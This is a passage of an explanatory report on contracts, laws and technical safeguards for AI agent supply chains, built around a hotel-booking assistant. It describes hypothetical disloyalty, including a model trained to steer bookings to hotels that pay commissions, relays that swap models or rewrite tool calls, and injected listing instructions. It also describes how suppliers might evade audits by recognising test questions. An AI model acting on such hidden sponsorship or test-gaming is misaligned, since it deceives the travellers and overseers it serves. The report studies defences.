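An indemnity is more useful if the customer does not have to prove which component failed. Mayer Brown's November article suggests that whichever party selected a technology should be responsible for the consequences. An agency that lets its vendor choose the model could then claim against the vendor whether the fault lay in the model or the tool. If the agency had insisted on a particular model, the vendor would be excused for failures caused by that choice, but only if it had raised the concern beforehand and tried to limit the damage.

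Suspension and exit rights let the customer act before proving anything. The contract can allow the customer to stop the agent, return to an earlier version or go back to manual work. Leaving the vendor is harder, because different models may respond differently to the same instructions. According to IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, the software company 6sense evaluates every new agent in seven areas and can reuse the tests when it changes models. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that few contracts seem to have been written with much thought about how to move data, models and agents out of a vendor's systems.

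### If the model maker starts selling placement

In a hypothetical case, the agency's assistant handles 100,000 bookings a year. The agency pays the vendor €240,000 a year, and the vendor passes €36,000 of that to the model maker. The maker then starts charging hotels €12 for each booking its model steers to them, and trains the next version to favour those hotels. The clauses ought to cover this kind of conflict.

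The list of subcontractors doesn't reveal the change, because the agency still uses the same companies. A notice of the new version, however, lets the vendor compare it with the old one. If the sponsors' share of recommendations rose from 20% to 40%, the vendor would need about 80 test requests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 per version. The vendor would also have to know which hotels to count as sponsors'. If the contract required it to test only whether bookings succeeded, the required test would miss the change because both versions would pass.

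The logs would show which rooms the tools returned and which one the model chose, so the agency could count how often the model passed over a cheaper, similar room. The agency still would not see the €12. It would learn of the €12 through the disclosure clause if the maker had given the vendor the same promise. Otherwise, the vendor could truthfully report that it knew of no commissions. A better clause would require the vendor to ask the maker about commissions and to tell the agency if the maker refused to answer.

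Once the agency suspected a problem, it could stop automatic bookings and ask for a model the vendor had already tested. Getting its money back would be harder. Suppose the maker steered 5,000 bookings, overcharging travellers by €40 each time, and the agency refunded the full €200,000. If its contract made the vendor liable for up to one year's fees, the agency could recover the full amount from the vendor. But under terms like Anthropic's, the vendor could recover at most €36,000 from the maker, and perhaps nothing, because the terms exclude indirect losses. That would leave the vendor with a loss of at least €164,000.

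The maker would have earned €60,000 from the hotels. Even if it were always caught and paid the full €36,000, it would keep €24,000. So a liability cap can make disloyalty profitable no matter how well the customer can detect it.

The liability cap may not apply if the maker acted deliberately. OpenAI's 2025 agreement removed the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, restricts a company's power to limit its liability for deliberate wrongs. But the vendor would have to prove intent, probably without access to the maker's training records or its contracts with hotels. Separate terms would govern the maker's dealings with those hotels. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, for example, cover sellers that send it product data and cap its liability to them at $1,000.

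### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some suppliers to cooperate even if the buyer cannot negotiate for it. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended text, says the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

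The duty does not apply to suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open-source MCP server could therefore be exempt. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may also recommend template contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

"High-risk" covers systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary hotel-booking assistant is not covered. Even for a hiring tool, Article 25(4) requires only what the provider needs for compliance, and it does not expressly require a supplier to reveal who pays it. A model maker could have to explain how it tested its model but not have to disclose a deal with a recruitment site.

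The Act's roles also fit real supply chains imperfectly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes those chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's categories. For example, an agent that finds its own tools may use one before any written agreement exists.

These duties are not yet in force. *AI Act State of Play* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the European Parliament and Council had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission consulted until 23 June on guidelines covering Article 25, according to the Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*.

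Until then, companies have to divide much of this work by contract. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Colorado's law on automated decisions, like the AI Act, gives developers and deployers different obligations. It advises companies to state which party bears each one.

### Laws on labelling paid results

Advertising law now applies to hotel bookings. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users see, for each ad and in real time, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons they were shown it. National regulators enforce the rule, together with the Commission for the largest platforms. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

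This law defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and spreads it to the public. A booking site that publishes hotels' listings fits this definition, but a private chat with an assistant may not, because the assistant writes its answer for one person. The law also applies to ads that a platform presents on its own interface. If a booking site sends a paid listing through its tool to another company's assistant, it is unclear whether Article 26 requires anyone to show the label there. Small companies, which would include many operators of tool servers, are mostly exempt.

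The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills part of this gap. It requires any trader that answers a consumer's search to clearly disclose ads and payments for a higher ranking. According to the 2019 law that added this rule, a higher commission can count as payment if it specifically leads to a better position. That seems to fit Expedia's Accelerator programme. The directive defines ranking without regard to the technology used, so it could well cover a chat answer. But in the placement example, the agency could not disclose commissions that the model maker had kept secret.

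In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive practices. Its Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that people would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. Its 2015 policy on ads that look like ordinary content takes a similar approach. In 2013 letters to search companies, the FTC said that a voice assistant reading results aloud should identify the paid ones audibly. By the same reasoning, an assistant that summarises a labelled hotel listing should keep the label.

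The guides and letters are not binding rules, so the FTC has to prove deception in each case. Travellers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state consumer laws may let them sue. The law seems to have had little effect on tool servers so far, since none of the ads Pouryousef and colleagues found met every disclosure requirement they checked.

### Banking rules as a model

European financial firms are subject to more developed rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical function, such as payments, the contract must give the firm and its regulator the right to inspect the supplier, require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and provide for a transition period when the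 contract ends.

A 2025 regulation extends these duties to subcontractors. The contract must say which critical services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The subcontractor must grant the same inspection rights as the main supplier does. The supplier must give advance notice of material changes to its subcontracting, and the bank can object and end the contract if the supplier still goes ahead.

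DORA thus makes several of the eight clauses compulsory. It also gives banks more bargaining power, because every bank has to ask for the same terms and a technology company that refuses them loses much of the financial market. A model maker has no such reason to agree when one travel agency asks alone. A similar law for AI agents could require inspection rights and notice of model changes, so that each customer wouldn't have to negotiate them.

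But DORA was designed to deal with outages and cyberattacks. Under DORA, a bank would know who was in its supply chain and have some power to inspect them, but the regulation contains no general duty to reveal commissions. The Commission also rejected a draft provision that would have made financial firms monitor the whole subcontracting chain, saying that DORA did not authorise it.

### Promises that few customers can enforce

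Large customers can already get some of these clauses by negotiating. Mayer Brown's October article warns vendors that experienced buyers take a blanket disclaimer as a sign of low confidence in the product, so competition puts some pressure on vendors. Makers of leading models face less competition, and a vendor that has built its product around one such model cannot easily threaten to leave. Ashfords' *Why fintechs should negotiate their AI supply chain before they scale* advises start-ups to tighten their supplier contracts when customers begin to depend on what was an experiment, since their first serious customer may otherwise force them to rebuild the chain.

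A well-drafted clause can't be enforced if nobody discovers the breach. The hotel that pays a secret commission and the company that receives it may be the only ones who know about it. A rival hotel that refused to pay and then lost bookings would have a reason to complain, and could give the agency or a regulator evidence that neither can get from the model's answers. Contracts and laws could make more use of such complaints, for example by letting hotels confidentially report requests for payment.

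Responsibility is also diluted when several firms contribute to the same harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A right to suspend the assistant can stop the harm without anyone having to establish blame. Compensation is much harder, because if the tool's ranking, the vendor's instructions and the model's training all favour hotel B, each firm can argue that the traveller would have ended up there anyway.

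Making the vendor answerable for the whole service avoids this argument, but only if the vendor has enough money or insurance to pay. Travellers usually cannot enforce the agency's contract with the vendor unless it gives them that right, and an agency that receives a share of the commission has little reason to enforce it for them.

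## Technical safeguards and how they have been tested

Technical safeguards can reveal some breaches of a supply contract and prevent others, but each addresses only a narrow question, such as which model wrote an answer or whether a relay altered it on the way.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A relay controls the model name it reports, so customers have to look in the answers for evidence of which model produced them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin fingerprint a model by asking it for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at randomness in different ways, so one might choose 7 too often while another avoids repeating a digit. Their program, IRIS, compares the answers with samples from known models. In a test with 17 models, IRIS named the right one 68% of the time from a single answer and 98% from 32.

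Questions about facts near the edge of a model's knowledge can also be used to fingerprint it, because each model reliably gets some of them right and others wrong. *KBF* (2026) uses such questions, and Wu and colleagues adapted the idea for their tests of 20 relays.

### A comparison test, step by step

In the relay test by Wu and colleagues, the relay and the official service each answer the same 25 questions five times, giving 125 answers per service. Fisher's exact test then compares the two sets by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

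If the official service gets 124 answers right, a relay fails the test at the usual 5% threshold when it gets at least eight wrong. Seven wrong answers give a p-value of 0.066, and eight give 0.036.

Now suppose the relay secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model that gets 80% of these questions right.

| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | Expected wrong answers out of 125 | Chance of failing the test |
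|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 2% |
| 25% | 7 | 40% |
| 50% | 13 | 95% |
| 100% | 25 | Nearly 100% |

Partial substitution is hard to detect because most of the answers still come from the right model. To have an 80% chance of catching a relay that substitutes on 10% of requests, the customer would need about 730 answers from each service. If the relay substituted on 5%, the customer would need about 2,100 from each. These figures assume that every answer is independent, but a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again, so asking new questions is better than repeating old ones.

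How well the test detects substitution depends heavily on the substitute. When Wu and colleagues' simulated relays replaced 10% of the answers, the test flagged 94.1% of those that used Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 5, but only 2.1% of those that used GPT-6 Luna. It never detected Luna in place of GPT-6 Astra when 10% of answers were replaced. The simulations reused the answers that had helped to select the questions, so the test may do worse in practice. With two rounds of its own questions, *KBF* reached a 95% detection rate once Kimi-K2 replaced Claude Opus on 23% of requests. It reached the same rate for GLM-5 in place of Claude Sonnet only when 55% of requests were replaced.

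Fewer requests are enough if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the real model would almost never give. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call such an answer a "tell". If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and a share q of its answers are tells, the number of requests needed to see at least one tell with probability 1 − δ is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

With ε = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 60 requests. Halving ε doubles the number of requests when there are clear tells, but can quadruple it when there are none. In one experiment, IRIS typically needed about 64 requests to detect 5% substitution and eight to detect 40%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, many of them close relatives, because the models in each pair were too similar. A version with stricter control of false alarms used 80 requests and detected 30% substitution 85% of the time.

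### Comparing the wording of answers

Questions with right and wrong answers cover only a small part of what a model does, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test that compares the text of answers. The test collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model it offers. It checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. In simulations, it detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as differing from the trusted copy, and each audit cost less than $1.

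Some of these differences may have been harmless, since honest suppliers may discourage repetition or adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for this. It runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer. It then estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. The test relies on the fact that a supplier's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves a few very unlikely ones.

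The supplier fails the test if the count exceeds what honest settings would normally produce. With 200 requests, this limit was five to eight answers, depending on the model and type of request. Mei and colleagues tested 26 services they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. The test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, an adapted version of Gao's test with the same allowance for honest variation never caught this substitution. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

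However, the test has large gaps. In one setting, up to a quarter of the answers came from an older version of the same model, and the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. Services that compressed the model to four bits per number passed when answers were short. Above all, the customer needs its own copy of the model, so the test works for open-weight models but not for GPT or Claude.

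A dishonest supplier can also prepare for tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a supplier could recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues used both a fingerprint and Gao's test in their study of shadow APIs, and cautioned that passing Gao's test does not certify that a service is faithful.

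Methods that provide better evidence require the supplier's cooperation, and Wu and colleagues describe several. In one, the supplier shares the random seeds it used to choose tokens, so a checker with a trusted copy of the model can compare the output token by token. Another verifies samples of the computation inside protected hardware. A supplier that saves money by substituting models has no reason to volunteer for these checks, so customers would have to require them by contract.

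### Signed answers

A relay can change an answer after the right model has written it. A digital signature lets the recipient detect such changes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, propose that the model's provider sign the part of each answer that makes software act, such as a tool's name and inputs. A small program on the customer's machine checks the signature before the AI agent acts, and rejects the answer if the signature is wrong or missing.

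The provider converts the important fields to a standard form before signing them, and the customer's program does the same before checking the signature. If the provider signed the exact text, honest relays would often invalidate the signature by reordering fields or changing spacing. The relay can still read the request and choose where to send it.

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme, called sign-c, on 411 altered answers from coding tasks, and it rejected them all. The best content filter, with a 5% false-alarm rate, caught 30% of the altered answers on one set of tasks and 9% on the other. Altered code often looks ordinary, so a filter has little to detect. In a separate test, sign-c accepted all 694 unaltered answers. It typically added 3 milliseconds to a response that took about 18 seconds.

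The signature does not cover ordinary prose, so a relay could change "Hotel A is better" to "Hotel B is better" without invalidating the signature, and the traveller might then book the wrong hotel herself. The scheme also works only if providers adopt it and customers get the provider's public key from somewhere the relay does not control. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not answers that a relay reassembles from a stream.

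*AEX* (2026) proposes that, in a chain of several intermediaries, each trusted one sign a record of how it changed the request or answer, so that the customer can trace the final text back to its source. But the signatures do not prove that an answer is true, that a particular model wrote it or that nobody added a hidden prompt. If a hotel paid a provider for a biased recommendation, the provider's signature on it would still be valid.

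### Relays sealed in attested hardware

A relay can also be built so that its own operator can't read or change messages, without any help from the model's provider. AEGIS, the design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, puts the part of the relay that handles messages inside an enclave, an area of a computer that even its operator can't read or modify. AEGIS relies on attestation, which is hardware-based cryptographic evidence of which program is running on a remote machine. The process has four steps.

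1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code. The customer, or a coding agent working for it, inspects the code and builds the program from it. It then calculates the program's hash, a short code that changes if the program does, and checks that a public log contains the same release.
2. At the start of each session, the customer's software sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a statement signed by the hardware platform, with the random number, the hash of the running program and the identity of the encrypted connection.
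3. If everything matches, the customer's software sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to one of the provider addresses built into the program, and returns the answer unchanged.

The relay's operator still manages accounts and billing, but it sees only encrypted messages and details such as their size, timing and token counts. It can't replace the model name in a request, add a system prompt or edit the answer. Because the provider's answer arrives intact, the customer can compare any token count in it with the relay's bill.

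AEGIS's designers tried four attacks, including rewriting tool calls and searching messages for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary relay, but AEGIS blocked them. For small requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 milliseconds more than the same relay without an enclave. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request, such as one containing images.

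This security requires AEGIS to give up some features that relays sell, such as converting messages between providers' formats. But the simpler program is easier to inspect, and the part that handles messages has only 851 lines of code. When the designers planted ten flaws to test whether coding agents could inspect it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, so an automated inspection could miss a serious flaw.

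The customer must still trust the hardware, the inspection of the code and the authorities that certify providers' web addresses. It must also trust the model's provider, which receives the request in readable form and could substitute a different model or favour a sponsor. An operator that records the size and timing of encrypted messages may also be able to reconstruct parts of a streamed answer.

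### Approved tools and records of data origin

A tool may change after a deployer approves it. MCP has no built-in way to detect this, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. The catalogue recommends that deployers store a hash of each approved definition, keep using the version they reviewed, and record changes in a log that nobody can rewrite.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that suppliers also sign their tools' definitions. Any change to the description, inputs or permissions would require a new signed version, and the deployer's software would ask for approval before using it. If a supplier changed a description from "searches hotels by city" to "the best choice for every trip", the deployer could refuse the update. But if the supplier started putting hotel B first in its results, the definition could stay the same.

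For tools that run on the deployer's own machine, a signature can cover the program as well as its description. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that this proves who published the program, but not what it does with data. The signature would also cover a hidden routine or a compromised component from another supplier. Tests before installation can miss a hidden routine that stays inactive. A local server usually runs for the whole session and receives the inputs of every call, so it could combine a traveller's destination from one request with her budget from another. Signing the proposed annotations for ads would likewise prove who made a declaration, not that it was true.

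Records of data origin can help dataset buyers. A supplier could sign a hash of every file and state where the examples came from, who labelled them and which model, if any, wrote them. The buyer could then detect later changes and trace a suspicious example to its source. The buyer could also retrain the model without one supplier's data and check whether a preference, such as one for certain hotels, disappeared.

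Data with an accurate record could still favor one party. The record would have to include the labels left out and the instructions given to any model that wrote examples to reveal the selected labels and hidden traits in the earlier experiments. Because the supplier writes the record, the buyer would also need a way to check it.

### Limiting what a component can do

A customer that can't verify a supplier's good faith can still limit the harm the supplier could do. A hotel assistant might need permission to search for rooms, but not to read the traveller's email. The deployer could let it book only after the traveller confirms, only through approved sites and only up to €200.

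The deployer's own software has to enforce these limits. Wu and colleagues recommend this because four relays returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden. Before running a call, the software should check the tool's name, inputs and destination against its own list of permissions, and discard the call if it is not allowed. This adds little delay, though frequent requests for confirmation may annoy travellers or teach them to approve everything. An assistant can still be disloyal within the limits. If a comparable room costs €150, an assistant that books hotel B for €190 stays below the maximum but costs the traveller an extra €40.

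CaMeL, a design for AI agents, prevents text returned by untrusted tools from determining the agent's actions. The model writes a short program based on the user's request before it reads any tool results, and separate software runs the program. A hotel's listing can supply a price, but an instruction in the listing to email the hotel the traveller's passport number can't add a step to the program. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, CaMeL and a similar design, FIDES, also label each result, mainly by the tool it came from and the inputs to the call. The software then blocks the result from reaching any recipient not cleared for that label.

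This protection can make an agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, Luo and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87.2% of tasks without an attack or defence. With CaMeL, it completed 37.9%, and none of the travel tasks. Travel plans often depend on what the agent finds along the way, which may explain why the loss was greatest there. Luo and colleagues measured usefulness in the same runs as attacks, so the attacks may have caused some of the loss. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own defence, with which the agent completed 80.9%.

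CaMeL was also not built to stop a relay from changing the model's answers. In tests, an adapted version of this attack succeeded in 50.1% of cases because the relay could insert an action into the program that CaMeL then ran. Signing the program would close that gap. Neither defence would help a traveller whose hotel tool returned honest-looking results in an order that hotel B had paid for.

### Training a model to protect its principal

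An assistant can't learn from external limits how to negotiate or which claims to believe. In *Loyal Agents*, a project separate from the Stanford initiative of the same name, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid leaking information that an opponent could exploit and to keep manipulative claims from changing their decisions. Their dataset contains 10,298 examples, including rental negotiations and financial advice.

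In the leakage exercises, the model replies to another party on its principal's behalf. A second model plays that party and tries to infer private facts from the reply. A judge, which is also a language model, gives the reply a score U from 0 to 1 for its progress on the task. It also scores how much of each private fact the opponent recovered. The leakage L is the average of these scores, weighted by how serious each disclosure would be, and the reward is

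R = U − 0.5L.

Suppose a traveller wants to hide the most she would pay for a room (weight 3) and the fact that her dates are flexible (weight 1). If a reply reveals only her maximum price, L is 3/4, and the reply scores 0.625 overall even with a perfect progress score. A reply that reveals nothing and has a progress score of 0.67 does slightly better.

In the manipulation exercises, the model chooses between options after reading both reliable evidence and misleading material, such as fabricated endorsements. The reward is

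R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F.

D is 1 if the model makes the choice that the reliable evidence supports, and 0 otherwise. F is the average degree to which that evidence supports the model's stated reasons. A correct choice with unsupported reasons scores 0.5, and a wrong choice scores at most −0.5. In both exercises, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

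The table shows the results for three small open-weight models, with two larger commercial models that did not receive this training.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
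| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 65.0% | – | 84.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 65.8% | – | 87.9% | – |

Training reduced leakage without making the models less useful, which is encouraging because a model could avoid leaks by refusing to talk. Without training, a prompt about loyalty raised Qwen's rate of correct decisions to 73.2%, higher than training achieved, but it barely reduced leakage. The trained models still leaked information by volunteering details nobody had asked for, and they sometimes reasoned badly from genuine evidence.

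The leakage results rely heavily on language models as judges. One DeepSeek model scored answers during training, and another from the same family scored the final test. If both judges made the same errors, training could have taught the models to exploit them. Huang and colleagues compared the judge with four human raters on 120 examples. The correlation was 0.78 for leakage and 0.74 for task progress, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the scores changed but the ranking of the models did not. The results for correct decisions are more reliable, because the test compares the model's choice with a fixed answer.

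The results could also depend on the opponent, which did not learn new tactics during training. Against a different opponent, Qwen kept 86.5% of its improvement in leakage and Llama kept 82.5%. But on another team's loyalty benchmark, Qwen's rate of leakage failures fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%, although other failures became much rarer.

A model might also protect a secret by lying. The researchers checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, and the rates were similar before and after training.

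The exercises tested whether models stayed loyal when outsiders tried to influence them, and the instructions did not favour a sponsor, so they don't show whether a trained model would resist a deployer that told it to sell hotel B. A model trained this way might ignore a false endorsement in a hotel listing, but it can't compare a room that the tool left out. The model's maker also decides what counts as loyalty during training, and could exempt its own products.

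### Matching safeguards to disloyal acts

For the hotel assistant, the safeguards cover different acts, and none of them directly reveals a commission that a tool's supplier keeps secret.

| Safeguard | Detects | Prevents | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and comparisons of answers | Frequent use of a clearly different model | Nothing directly | Rare substitution, close relatives, suppliers that recognise tests |
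| Signed answers | Changes to signed tool calls | Software acting on those changes | Edited prose, a disloyal provider |
| Relay in attested hardware | A relay running unapproved code | The operator reading or changing messages, or replacing the model name | A disloyal provider, flaws missed in the code, clues from size and timing |
| Signed and pinned tool definitions | A changed description or permission | Use of the new version without approval | Biased results from an unchanged definition |
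| Records of data origin | Altered files, undeclared sources if somebody checks | Nothing directly | Biased selection, hidden traits, false records |
| Permissions enforced by the deployer | Forbidden tool calls | Actions outside the limits | A worse hotel within the limits |
| Separating tool results from the choice of actions | Data flows that break the rules | Instructions in a listing adding new actions | Paid ranking, a program altered by a relay |
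| Loyalty training | Nothing directly | Some leaks and some decisions based on false claims | Omitted hotels, biases its maker trained in |
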